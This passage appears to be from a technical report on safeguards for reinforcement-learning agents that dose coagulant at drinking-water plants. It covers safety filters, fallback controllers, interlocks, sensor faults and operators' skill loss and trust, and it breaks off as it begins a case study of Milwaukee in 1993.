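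Now suppose the model is slightly wrong and the mud needs 14 mg/L. The dose would already have to be 12, but the rate limit allows only 11.5, so the plan the filter just approved will fail. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model's assumptions can make a filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem that steers the system back to where the filter works. This problem always has a solution because it allows temporary violations. Their earlier filter already allowed for an uncertain model by widening its safety margins. It therefore guarantees safety only with a chosen probability, such as 99%, and only if the model's error estimates are correct.

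Some filters look only one step ahead. They use a control barrier function $b(x)$, which measures the margin left before a limit, and in a simple form require

$$b(x_{k+1})\ge(1-\alpha)\,b(x_k)$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If filtered water is at 0.06 NTU and the limit is 0.1, the margin is 0.04. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the margin at the next step must be at least 0.02. This rule is cheap to compute but suits coagulant badly, because a dose chosen now has no effect on the next reading. The plant would have to apply the rule to a prediction that includes the doses already moving through the tank.

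Shields work similarly. In the version that Schoellig and colleagues describe, software simulates what would happen if the fallback controller took over straight after the agent's action. If the fallback could keep the system within its limits from there, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the fallback immediately acts instead.

Both methods need a safe place for the plan to end. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) could prove that a filter of this kind was valid for a simulated car because the car can always stop. A treatment plant can stop too, but only until its reservoir runs low. Computing every safe state in advance would avoid the need for a plan, but the same paper puts the practical limit at about six continuous variables. Liu used twelve items to describe even the simple Drayton Valley pilot.

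### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex arrangement takes control away from the agent altogether. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) describe its three parts as a high-performance controller that nobody has to trust, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), the monitor should switch to the simple controller if the agent's next action would, within one step, put the system in a state where the simple controller might not be able to keep it safe. At the invented plant, the simple controller could be the feedforward rule that adds 0.05 mg/L for each extra NTU in the river.

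Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, switch controllers when

$$s^\top P s\ \ge\ \varepsilon$$

where $s$ describes how far the system is from its normal state. The matrix $P$ scales the left side so that it equals 1 at the edge of the safe region, and $\varepsilon$ is below 1 so that the switch comes before the edge. With a single reading, the left side is just the square of the fraction of the way to the limit.

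Suppose the membrane at the invented plant normally runs at 30 kilopascals and must not exceed 50. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.25, the monitor switches to the fallback halfway between the two, at 40 kilopascals. If the pressure is climbing by 0.5 kilopascals a minute and the fallback's dose takes 30 minutes to work, the pressure will peak at 55. The monitor has to switch by 35 to stay within the limit, so $\varepsilon$ must be about 0.06. If the pressure were climbing twice as fast, the monitor would have to switch by 20, which is below the normal pressure, and the agent would never run. A monitor at this plant therefore needs an earlier sign of trouble than membrane pressure, such as turbidity in the river.

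After a switch, the fallback in Cao's system keeps control for a minimum period. Otherwise the two controllers might alternate rapidly, which Nesti and colleagues warn can itself make a system unstable. Cao and colleagues also run both controllers all the time, so the fallback's action is available as soon as the monitor switches to it. The guarantee depends on the monitor's sensors, a threshold that leaves enough time, and a fallback that can recover from every state in which it takes over. A person has to take over when the fallback can't recover.

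### Interlocks

At the invented plant, an interlock could close the valve to the reservoir whenever a second turbidity meter, on the filtered water, reads above 0.3 NTU. The agent could still choose a badly wrong dose, but the cloudy water would not reach the reservoir.

An interlock adds much less protection if it can fail for the same reason as the agent. Suppose the agent would send unsafe water to the reservoir once a year without an interlock, and the interlock fails one time in 100. If their failures are unrelated, unsafe water gets through about once a century. Now suppose both use the same turbidity meter, and faults in that meter cause one in ten of the agent's failures. The interlock misses all of those, so unsafe water gets through about once every nine years.

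Nesti and colleagues separate the agent from the safety functions within one computer. An ordinary operating system runs the agent, and an isolated one handles the sensors, the equipment, the monitor and the safe controller. They reject separate computers because some robots can't spare the space, weight or power. A water plant has room for a separate meter and relay, which would keep working if the agent's computer had a fault or came under cyberattack. ENEOS kept its existing interlocks for a similar reason, so the agent was never the only barrier.

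| Safeguard | What it guarantees | What the guarantee depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Range and rate limits | The requested dose stays within fixed bounds | Flow meter, pump, protected settings |
| Constrained training | Violations stay within a budget on average | The simulator or data used in training |
| Predictive safety filter | The plant stays within its limits, often only with a stated probability | Model, present readings, a safe end state |
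| Simplex arrangement | A simpler controller takes over while it can still recover | Monitor's sensors and threshold, the fallback itself |
| Interlock | A fixed action follows a fixed reading | Its own sensor, relay and valve |

### When a sensor is wrong

Suppose the river at the invented plant rises from 20 to 80 NTU. Under the feedforward rule, the dose should rise from 10 to 13 mg/L. But dirt is blocking the light in the river's turbidity meter, which still reads 20. The agent keeps the dose at 10, or even cuts it to 9.5 to save money. Both doses are within the limits of 8 and 14 mg/L, and the cut is within the rate limit, but the water gets at least 3 mg/L too little coagulant while the fault lasts. Limits on the dose can't prevent this, because they must allow 10 mg/L for when the river really is at 20 NTU.

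Most of the other safeguards fail too if they rely on the same meter. A safety filter would plan for a clean river and approve the dose. The feedforward fallback would also choose 10 mg/L, so switching to it would change nothing. A monitor that checked membrane pressure might detect the problem after about half an hour, and the interlock would act once cloudy water reached its separate meter.

The remedy is mostly ordinary maintenance and software that compares readings that should agree. For example, an alarm could sound if the membrane pressure rose while the river meter's reading stayed flat. The plant could also stop the agent from lowering the dose whenever two turbidity meters disagreed by more than a set amount.

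### Tight limits or loose ones?

The operator also has to decide how much room to give the agent. Suppose the usual dose at the invented plant is 10 mg/L and a surge of mud needs 13:

| Allowed range (mg/L) | Largest possible saving | Shortfall in the surge, agent at the top | Shortfall in the surge, agent at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 to 10.5 | 5% | 2.5 mg/L | 3.5 mg/L |
| 8 to 14 | 20% | None | 5 mg/L |
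| 0 to 20 | 100% | None | 13 mg/L |

The narrowest range rules out a saving as large as the 13% that RL Core reports for Drayton Valley, and it stops even a perfect agent from treating the mud properly. The widest range would let an agent turn the coagulant off, as Liu's first agent did. The middle range allows a useful saving and the right response to the surge, but an agent stuck at 8 mg/L would still do a lot of harm.

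A range that moves with the river gives better protection. The operator might allow 1 mg/L either side of the feedforward rule, giving a range of 9 to 11 at 20 NTU and 12 to 14 at 80. The agent could then cut the dose by up to 10% in clean water and never be more than 1 mg/L short, as long as the rule was right. But this range again depends on the turbidity meter. If the meter were dirty, the range would stay at 9 to 11, and an agent that had detected the rising pressure could not raise the dose to 13. It would be safer to let the agent exceed the moving range when a second sensor supports it, and to keep 8 to 14 as the outer bounds.

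An agent controlled real equipment in the heating network at the ETA Research Factory. To keep the operation stable, its designers limited it to 81 combinations of settings and required each power unit to run for at least three hours once started. Lademann and colleagues caution that such restrictions can exclude the best solution. The agent performed poorly, but nobody has measured how much the restrictions contributed.

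*Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) describes a method for chemical processes in which the agent tunes only the numbers in a hand-written operating recipe and in the simple controllers beneath it. The paper reports that this method needs much less data than ordinary reinforcement learning and handles limits better. Operators can also read the recipe, which helps them decide how far to trust it.

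### Simulated and real tests

Safety filters have performed very well in some simulations. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, tested three filters on a standard model of four connected water tanks, adding noise to a conventional controller's commands. Without a filter, the tanks broke their limits in 41% of steps at one noise level and 49% at a higher one. Each filter cut this to zero over 100 runs of 100 steps. If each step were a five-minute dosing decision, the runs would cover about five weeks of operation, which is too short to learn much about rare failures.

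The same researchers got a very different result with a simulated cart balancing a pole. When the cart had to follow a moving target under moderate noise, it broke its limits in 23% of steps without a filter and 68% with an ordinary predictive filter. At the highest noise level, the predictive filter found no solution. The researchers blame its short planning horizon. The filter's model was also a linear approximation of the cart, so this is a fairly clear example of how a safeguard can make things worse when its model is poor.

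Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a filter without giving it a model, and it had no violations in any of these tests. Their method for proving such a filter safe needs a model, though, and so far covers only linear systems without uncertainty. The test results are more relevant to a river plant than the proof, but they come entirely from simulation.

Penalties in the reward can also look adequate in simulation. *Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues, 2025) includes a simulated dam where the agent chooses how much water to release each day and loses reward for requesting a physically impossible release. Over 13 simulated years, the agent avoided overflows much better than four simple rules did. However, one of those rules released random amounts, so the comparison was not very demanding. An impossible request also does no damage in a simulator.

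Nesti and colleagues tested the Simplex arrangement in hardware on a pendulum and a small rover, and found that the fallback prevented faults caused by the learning component. Cao and colleagues used their own version on a four-legged robot. These machines react far faster than a coagulant plant.

The heating network is a closer match to a treatment plant. When the factory was in production, the fallback took over only if the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank left the range of 45 to 85°C. But the target for the heat supply was 70°C, measured at the top of the tank, so the agent could deliver heat well below the target without triggering the fallback. A fallback set to prevent danger may still allow poor service, so a water plant would need a separate rule for water that is legal but worse than usual.

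### When the agent keeps learning

Dose limits, fallback controllers and interlocks still work when an agent's policy changes in service, because they don't depend on how the agent chooses its actions. A safety filter also works with any policy, provided that the filter's own model stays accurate.

Certificates for a particular policy are less durable, because every update to the policy requires a new calculation. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026) trained a heating and cooling agent in simulation, then calculated how much a change in its readings could change its output. From this they certified that the building would stay within its limits with about 2°C to spare, but only under the policy as it stood at the end of training.

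*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical test, again only in simulation. The test runs a finished policy through stress scenarios and then approves it, rejects it or abstains. If it abstains, a conventional controller runs the process. On a simulated paper mill and a simulated chemical plant, 4.4% of the approvals went to unsafe policies, compared with 8.6% for the best competing method, and the test approved or rejected 88.6% of policies. A policy counted as safe if it failed in no more than 5% of the test scenarios, which would be far too lenient for drinking water. The statistical guarantee also assumes that the policy comes from the same population as those used to calibrate the test. Jang and colleagues note that selecting policies or changing how they are trained can break this assumption. A plant would be selecting policies if it tried ten updates and installed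 the one that looked best.

Learning in service can also involve exploration, which means trying actions that don't look best to find out what they do. If the invented plant's agent moved the dose up or down at random in 5% of its decisions, it would run about 14 small experiments a day. Most would be harmless within the limits of 8 to 14 mg/L, but cutting the dose just as mud arrived might do harm. The operator could forbid exploration whenever the river was above 40 NTU, but the agent would then learn less about those conditions, when a good dose matters most.

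The best direct evidence on agents that learn while in service comes from an occupied home in Indiana. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) compares a learning agent with a predictive controller, each of which ran the home's heat pump for a month. The agent had first learned from past data. It saved 20.9% of the heating energy and the predictive controller saved 18.1%, but the uncertainty was too large for the difference to mean much. The agent also kept the house cooler, which probably explains part of its saving. The occupants reported discomfort once soon after the agent started, while it was adapting, and twice more midway through the month. They could complain because they could feel the cold, but people can't taste *Cryptosporidium* in their drinking water.

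A plant can avoid the problem by freezing the policy, as ENEOS apparently does, or compromise by updating it on a schedule. A copy of the agent learns from the plant's data while the approved version keeps control, and engineers replay difficult periods, such as last year's spring melt, to see what doses the copy would have chosen. If they install a new version every Monday, the policy's latest river data is on average three and a half days old, or half a day old if they update it daily. Bloor and colleagues describe a real bioreactor, used to grow algae or similar organisms, whose agent was trained on a PID controller's records and then trained further each day. The agent tracked the target acidity better with less control effort. Whether each new version needs fresh approval depends partly on the law, but the plant should keep the previous version ready to restore either way.

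If the agent learns continuously, the limits around it should stay fixed. Cao and colleagues keep a verified controller fixed while the agent learns. Whenever that controller takes over, its safe actions replace the agent's unsafe ones in the agent's stored training data. Likewise, if an ordinary limit reduces the agent's request from 15 mg/L to 10.5, the data must show 10.5. Otherwise the agent will learn that 15 mg/L produces the water that 10.5 produced, and it will act on that mistake as soon as an operator widens the range.

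## Can an operator who has given up the fine control still supervise it?

Most safeguards around an agent still rely on a person to adjust the limits and to take over when the fallback controller can't handle a situation. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation makes people worse at this kind of work. The paper is mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft.

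### Bainbridge's argument

Designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks nobody knows how to automate. In practice, those tasks are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots the target and then oscillates around it. Lack of practice most affects the sense of how much to adjust and when, so an operator who has only watched for a few years may perform like a beginner. At the invented dosing plant, an operator who had forgotten the half-hour delay could keep adding coagulant until the membrane pressure responded, and overshoot as the crude rule did. The operator would then struggle to tell whether odd readings came from a fault or from their own corrections. People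 also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

Knowledge of the plant fades in a similar way. According to Bainbridge, people develop it by using it and seeing the results, and remember little of what they learn only in a classroom. The first automated plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge doubted that later generations would have the same skills. Drayton Valley's current operators used to choose the coagulant dose themselves, but someone hired ten years from now may never have done so.

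An operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing recently. Bainbridge reports that manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, preparation that someone answering an alarm at 3 a.m. hasn't had.

Watching is also difficult. Experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. The agent in the invented plant makes six decisions in that time, most of them unremarkable. Operators therefore have to rely on alarms, and somebody then has to notice when an alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

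Water Online's *Who Will Replace Your Best Operator?* (2026) describes such a failure at a small water utility in 2003. A level sensor had drifted, so the pumps kept filling a tank that was already full. The control system displayed an alarm on a screen that nobody was watching, and a homeowner eventually called about the noise. Mike Karl, who wrote the column, was then training as an operator and had to decide overnight how long the system could run with the pumps off. The operations manager was also new, and the construction documents didn't explain the tank's operating levels. The system was ordinary automation with no learning agent, but its failure still left two newcomers with a decision they weren't ready for.

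Bainbridge points out that a plant automates a decision because the computer makes it better than a person, then asks a person to judge whether the computer is right. Suppose a jar test at the invented plant suggests 10 mg/L and the agent chooses 8.7. The lower dose could reflect a fault or the 13% saving that the utility bought the agent for. An operator can't check the agent's calculation in real time, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

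Automatic control may hide a fault by compensating for it, so even acceptable results can be misleading. Suppose the invented plant's dosing pump wears out and delivers 2% less each day than the day before, while the river stays at 20 NTU and needs a true dose of 10 mg/L. As the water gets slightly cloudier, the agent requests a little more coagulant, so the treated water looks normal. The treated water gets worse only after the request reaches the ceiling of 14 mg/L on the 17th day. An operator dosing by hand would probably have noticed much earlier that the usual setting no longer worked. An alarm that compared the agent's request with the feedforward rule, and sounded at a gap of 1 mg/L, would catch the fault on the fifth day.

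A person who no longer takes part in controlling a plant loses the practice and the up-to-date knowledge of its state that they would need to take over again. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

Later researchers turned this into a testable prediction that the more a system automates, the better results should be while it works and the worse they should be when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. DOA, or degree of automation, rises as a system takes over more stages of a task or acts with less human involvement.

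The main evidence is a meta-analysis that Onnasch led in 2014. It combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when they are opposite and around 0 when they are unrelated.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau as automation increased |
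|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the system's state | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |

The averages support Bainbridge, but they measure how consistently performance changed, not by how much. A tau of −0.34 could mean that operators took two seconds longer to respond or that they lost control altogether. Only five of the nine experiments on taking over found that operators did worse at it with more automation.

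The pattern was stronger in six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, with a tau of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for taking over. A water plant makes the same change when it replaces a forecast display with an agent that picks the dose, so the second figure looks alarming. However, only two of the six experiments appear to have measured taking over, and members of Onnasch's team ran both. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

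In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, one of the 18 papers, Endsley and Kaber (1999) found that people recovered worse from a failure when the system had been carrying out the actions for them. Automating the choice of action lowered their workload and improved their awareness. This suggests that the harm may come from automating the execution of actions rather than the choice of them. If that holds for water plants, much of the harm began with automatic pumps, long before anyone installed an agent.

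### Licensed operators in a realistic control room

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the prediction on licensed crews. The crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Their awareness rose with automation, but the researchers found no effect on workload or on how well the crews handled failures.

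*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides by Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), describes two related experiments. In a French simulator in 2002, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no measurable effect on handling failures, awareness or workload. But most of the participants were engineers who worked alone and didn't have to use the computerised procedures, though a later table lists them as licensed operators. In a 2009 experiment at the Halden research project in Norway, automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when systems failed. The researchers identified 17 probable out-of-the-loop events among 144 cases and, after experts reviewed them, concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent.

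The most important objection in Wickens and Onnasch's reply to the 2020 study is that the simulated failure was in the plant, not the automation. A valve failed to close while the computerised procedures kept working. The lumberjack effect is about failures of the automation itself, such as a system that recommends the wrong step. Software that helps crews manage faults might well improve their handling of a stuck valve.

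The awareness measure is also disputed. Crews judged which readings were important, and Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. Jamieson and Skraaning defend the measure because it detected differences between scenarios and worked well in another Halden experiment. Wickens and colleagues add that eight crews per condition may be too few to detect an effect on handling failures. The crews also rated their out-of-the-loop difficulty higher with more automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

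Tao found the opposite result on awareness in another set of nuclear experiments, which compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures. As automation increased, performance improved and workload fell, but operators became less aware of the plant's state. The two findings can't both hold for every kind of procedure and every measure of awareness, so relying on either alone would be unwise.

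The studies disagree much less if they are about different events. When mud reaches the invented plant and the agent responds correctly, the agent is like the computerised procedures, and an operator with its help may do better than one without it. When dirt covers the turbidity meter and the agent cuts the dose, the automation is wrong. Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment provides little evidence about the second case. The meta-analysis covers it, but mostly with students on simpler tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from a laboratory task may not carry over. That warning is fair, and it also holds for applying results from nuclear crews to water plants, because a nuclear crew has several licensed people who can check one another, while many water operators work alone or visit a plant once a day.

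*Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) now gives more attention to automation failures. The presentation lists automation that hides component faults, that keeps pursuing its goals after an undetected fault, and that behaves erratically because of a bad sensor. The worn pump and the dirty meter at the invented plant both fit this list. Halden has designed new experiments to study such failures with single operators. These experiments should be more relevant to a small water plant than the earlier work with crews.

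### How quickly skill fades

Barbara Frank and Annette Kluge, psychologists at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, measured skill loss on a simulated wastewater plant. Their 2018 paper, *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, reports three studies with 80 engineering students each. The students spent two hours in the first week learning to start up the plant by setting valves and heaters in the right order and at the right time. In the first study, the start-up had 13 steps and a three-minute limit. The second study added steps that depended on temperatures, and the third added a second sequence to run in parallel.

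A week later, three of the four groups in each study had a refresher of about 30 minutes, and the control group had none. The practice group started the plant four times and could consult the manual. The skill-test group had one attempt without help, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on it. The third group rehearsed on a computer by putting steps in order and finding errors, without operating the plant. In the third week, all four groups started the plant again, and the researchers measured how much purified gas it produced.

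| Refresher | Output kept, fixed sequence | Output kept, conditional steps | Output kept, parallel sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with the manual | 63% | 28% | 68% |
| One skill test | 37% | 39% | 33% |
| Rehearsal without operating | Starting figure misprinted | Under 1% | 34% |
| None | 25% | 5% | 9% |

These percentages compare each group's average output in the third week with its average best run after training. In the first study, the control group's output fell from 337 to 83 litres, while the practice group's fell from 329 to 207. Practice gave the best results overall, though not on every measure. With conditional steps, the skill-test group kept more of its output, but the difference was too small to rule out chance, and the practice group made fewer mistakes. The practice group also had the advantage of starting the plant four times, while the skill-test group started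 it only once, so the studies can't separate the benefit of practising from the benefit of more repetitions.

The students also had to check the level in one tank while they worked. In the first study, the control group fell from 1.9 of 3 possible checks after training to 0.3 in the third week, while the practice group fell from 1.8 to 1.2. People who struggle to remember a procedure seem to have less attention left for anything else, which supports Bainbridge's concern about operators who have to take over and diagnose a fault at the same time.

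A student with two hours' training will probably forget faster than an operator with ten years on the same plant, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to experienced staff. They are more relevant to new operators who join after the agent is installed. Starting up a plant from a fixed list is also easier to drill than judging a dose for river conditions nobody has seen before. Ruhr-Universität Bochum (2022), summarising a later review by Kluge and others, reports that less experienced staff gain more from practical exercises than from going over a task mentally.

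### Too much trust and too little

Operators who have kept their skills still have to decide when to use them. Lee (1992) studied this choice on a simulated pasteurisation plant in the thesis *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*. Participants could run each of three controls automatically or by hand, and the software introduced faults. Over four experiments, participants repeatedly rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control.

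A fault reduced trust gradually over several trials. Trust, self-confidence and each person's general leaning for or against automation together accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in how much people used the automatic controllers. The same pattern appeared in a further experiment with different faults. In the last experiment, people checked the automation more often when they distrusted it, which suggests that some distrust is useful.

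If operators decide whether to rely on the agent partly by comparing it with themselves, losing skill can affect their trust in it. An operator who hasn't set a dose for two years may keep running an agent they doubt because taking over feels worse. Bainbridge mentions the reverse, a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching the process to manual. Those operators presumably still believed they could run it.

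Jieun Lee (2020) repeated a 1996 experiment on a simulated pasteuriser with 12 male students. In the original, any sign of incompetence reduced trust in the automation, even when it didn't affect the plant's output. Distrust of one function spread to other functions of the same component, but not to a separate component. Lee's students used automatic control more than the original participants, and their trust depended mostly on how dependable the automation was. With so few people, the difference may be due to chance, or people may have become more used to automation in the 24 years between the experiments. Either way, a plant can't assume its younger and older operators will trust an agent equally.

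Trusting automation too much and trusting it too little have both caused harm outside the laboratory. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automatic navigation failed and the crew didn't step in. They also describe paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the potential benefit.

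Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* gives a rare account of how trust in a learning agent changed at the ENEOS plant. A member of the production team recalls that operators telephoned several times during the 35-day run to ask whether they could stop the agent, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Six months of reviewing its recommendations evidently hadn't removed the surprise of seeing it act. Since the run needed basically no intervention, the agent presumably stayed on after each call.

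Nothing went wrong, but the calls are a little worrying because some operators asked permission before stopping the agent, even though they were able to stop it at any time. At a tower where people used to adjust the valves every 15 minutes, the delay from a short call may not matter. A plant should still tell operators in advance that they can stop the agent on their own judgement and won't have to justify a false alarm.

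The same team says operators now feel comfortable with the agent and that people can gain know-how by watching it. Both claims are plausible, but they come from managers and production staff in a vendor's customer story, and nobody has tested whether the operators can now control the tower better by hand. One interviewee says a person can't operate both valves at the same time, so operators may be unable to copy some of what the agent does.

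In another answer, the team rates the reliability of the agent and its current model at "100%". It also mentions the plant's safety instruments and the option of returning to normal operation, which are better reasons for confidence. But normal operation here meant adjusting the valves by hand, which may be much harder after more than four years with the agent.

A long record without trouble can mislead even careful operators. Suppose the invented plant's agent makes a choice every five minutes and one in 10,000 is bad, or about one every 35 days. An operator who looks at the screen once an hour sees one choice in 12 and would come across a bad one roughly every 14 months. Most of the staff would honestly report that the agent never makes mistakes. If the agent learns in service, some of their experience is with earlier versions of its policy. The pasteuriser experiments used conventional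 controllers, so they don't show how well people adjust their trust when the controller keeps changing.

### Keeping operators able to step in

Bainbridge's simplest remedy is to give operators manual control for a short period in each shift. That is not much use for coagulant, whose full effect can take three hours to appear. At the invented plant, the operator could instead do a jar test each day and write down a dose before looking at the agent's choice. The test would maintain the operator's judgement and check the river without relying on the turbidity meter. Operators might do the test absently if the result had no consequences, so a difference of more than 1 mg/L between the two doses could require a second test and a check of the meter.

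The plant could also run on the operator's own dose one day a week. If the agent normally saves 10% of the coagulant, this would reduce the average saving to about 8.6%. The plant could then regularly compare the operator's dosing with the agent's in the same season. Frank and Kluge's results support regular practice in general, but none of these studies tested manual days with an agent in control the rest of the time. The main weakness is that the plant would choose calm days, so operators would get the least practice in the conditions where they are most likely to have to take over.

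Simulator drills can cover those conditions. Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025), in *What should I do now?*, tested two short refreshers in the chemical industry, which they say has no standard for such training like those in aviation and shipping. In the first, 24 trainee technicians practised emergencies in virtual reality and afterwards made fewer errors and responded faster. In the second, 45 employees played a teamwork game at work over three sessions, and their awareness and use of teamwork skills improved. These field results are encouraging, but the groups were small. The second test compared people only with themselves before the training, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra attention.

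A drinking-water plant may not need virtual reality. Bainbridge thought that a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process and that only fast reactions required a realistic one. Where engineers have already built a simulator to train the agent, as at Drayton Valley, operators could use it to practise a spring melt with the agent switched off, or with a dirty meter that they have to find. The drills should vary, because no simulator includes faults that nobody has thought of, and people trained only to follow instructions may not know what to do when the instructions don't fit. This training adds an expense when the agent is supposed to be saving money. Bainbridge noted that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest spending on training, since their operators get the least practice at work.

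Better displays are cheaper, but the evidence for them is weaker. A screen at the invented plant could show the next hour of planned doses, the predicted water quality, and how close each dose is to its limit. An operator who saw a planned cut in dose just as rain began upstream could cancel the cut before it happened. A policy chooses only the present action, so the software would need a model of the plant to predict later doses, and errors in the model could make those predictions wrong. Bainbridge suggested showing target values, but warned that operators won't watch a screen if the controller almost never fails. Information that is very easy to take in may also teach people less about the process. Onnasch's meta-analysis found no benefit from clearer displays, but it included too few experiments to rule one out. Displays are probably most useful with an alarm that prompts the operator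 to look at them.

Keeping the agent in advisory mode is one way to try to keep people involved, though Bainbridge was sceptical of this approach. People who follow advice react more slowly than people who work out the action themselves, and they get no practice in working it out. Bainbridge cites one experiment in which a computer aid made results worse because operators made the decision anyway and then had the extra work of checking the computer. Asking for the operator's dose before showing the agent's would avoid part of this, but would give the operator more work.

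The last remedy is to limit how many agents one person oversees. In research that Bainbridge reviewed, people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit, so giving an operator more to do isn't always harmful. The limit should depend on how often several plants need help at once. Suppose one operator oversees agents at five plants, each of which needs a person 3% of the time. If their problems were unrelated, two or more plants would need the operator at once less than 1% of the time. But if all five draw from the same river, one storm could bring mud to every plant within a few hours. If the operator needs 20 minutes to understand each plant before acting, the fifth plant waits 80 minutes plus the time spent fixing the first four. A utility that wants one person to oversee five plants would do better to choose plants on different rivers, or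 to have more operators on call when heavy rain is forecast.

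## Who should act when the plant leaves normal operation?

A plant can leave normal operation when a storm muddies the river, operators take filters out of service or clean meters, pumps fail, or a fire in town suddenly drains the supply. Whether a learning agent should keep control at such times depends on whether it can detect what has changed and how soon someone or something has to act.

### What the agent can detect, and how much time there is

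Planned changes of mode are the easiest to handle because the control system can send the agent the current mode. Janjua and colleagues explain that a backwash changes even the range of valid sensor readings, so an agent that didn't receive the mode could mistake a normal backwash for a fault. The agent can't predict an unscheduled shutdown for repairs, but the operator can put the agent on hold before the shutdown starts.

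Cleaning a sensor makes its reading jump even though the water stays the same. Before cleaning, an operator could press a button that holds the dose until the readings settle. Drift is harder to spot because the reading changes slowly, and the agent needs a second instrument to compare it with. *Artificial intelligence provides sustainable solutions for clean drinking water in rural community* (Davidson, 2021) reports that researchers at the Drayton Valley pilot plant fouled the filters on purpose to find out how many sensors they would need to follow such changes.

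During a fire, the agent can detect that the flow has risen but not why. Many plants have dedicated fire pumps that start without the agent, but the agent may still have to handle water passing through the treatment tank faster, which leaves the coagulant less time to work, and the reservoir emptying sooner.

The amount of stored water largely determines whether a person can respond in time. Suppose the invented dosing plant stores four hours' supply of treated water, and cloudy water comes through the filter at night. The operator on call takes 10 minutes to answer, 40 to drive in and 20 to find the cause. A corrected dose may then need three hours to take full effect, so the whole response could take 4 hours and 10 minutes. If an interlock has closed the valve to the reservoir, the town would run out of stored water 10 minutes before the plant could replace it. If a fire doubles demand,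 the stored water lasts only two hours. The plant therefore needs an automatic response that starts correcting the dose before the operator arrives.

| Departure | Can the agent detect it? | Time to act | Who or what should act first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned change of mode | Yes, if it receives the mode | Known in advance | The plant's fixed sequence, with the agent on hold |
| Sensor cleaning | Only if someone flags it | At once | Operator, by putting the agent on hold |
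| Sensor drift | Only by comparing instruments | Hours to weeks | Operator, after an alarm; fallback controller if the gap is large |
| Spring melt | Usually | Minutes to hours | Agent, within limits the operator has set |
| Fire or other sudden demand | The flow, but not the cause | Minutes | Fixed pump controls, then operator |
| Equipment failure | Often, but it may compensate and hide it | Seconds to days | Interlock or fallback controller, then operator |
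| Contamination | Only if it changes something the instruments measure | Before water leaves the reservoir | Interlock, then operator and health officials |
| Intrusion or mistaken entry | Unreliably, since an intruder may alter readings too | Seconds to minutes | Physical limit, then operator |

The agent should act first only during the spring melt. A good reason for operators to take over dosing then is evidence that the agent has misjudged the water, such as filtered water that is much cloudier than it predicted. A river at 80 NTU is not enough reason on its own, because frequent adjustment is most useful in those conditions.

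Three well-documented incidents show how these rules might work in practice. None involved a learning agent, so they are evidence about people, alarms and limits, and any conclusion about agents is an inference.

### Milwaukee, 1993

In the spring of 1993, *Cryptosporidium* passed through one of Milwaukee's two drinking-water plants. *Public Water Supply Contamination* (Marsh, 2023) reports that about 403,000 people fell ill and 69 died. Both plants had switched their coagulant from alum to polyaluminium chloride the previous September. Rapid snowmelt and record rain followed.

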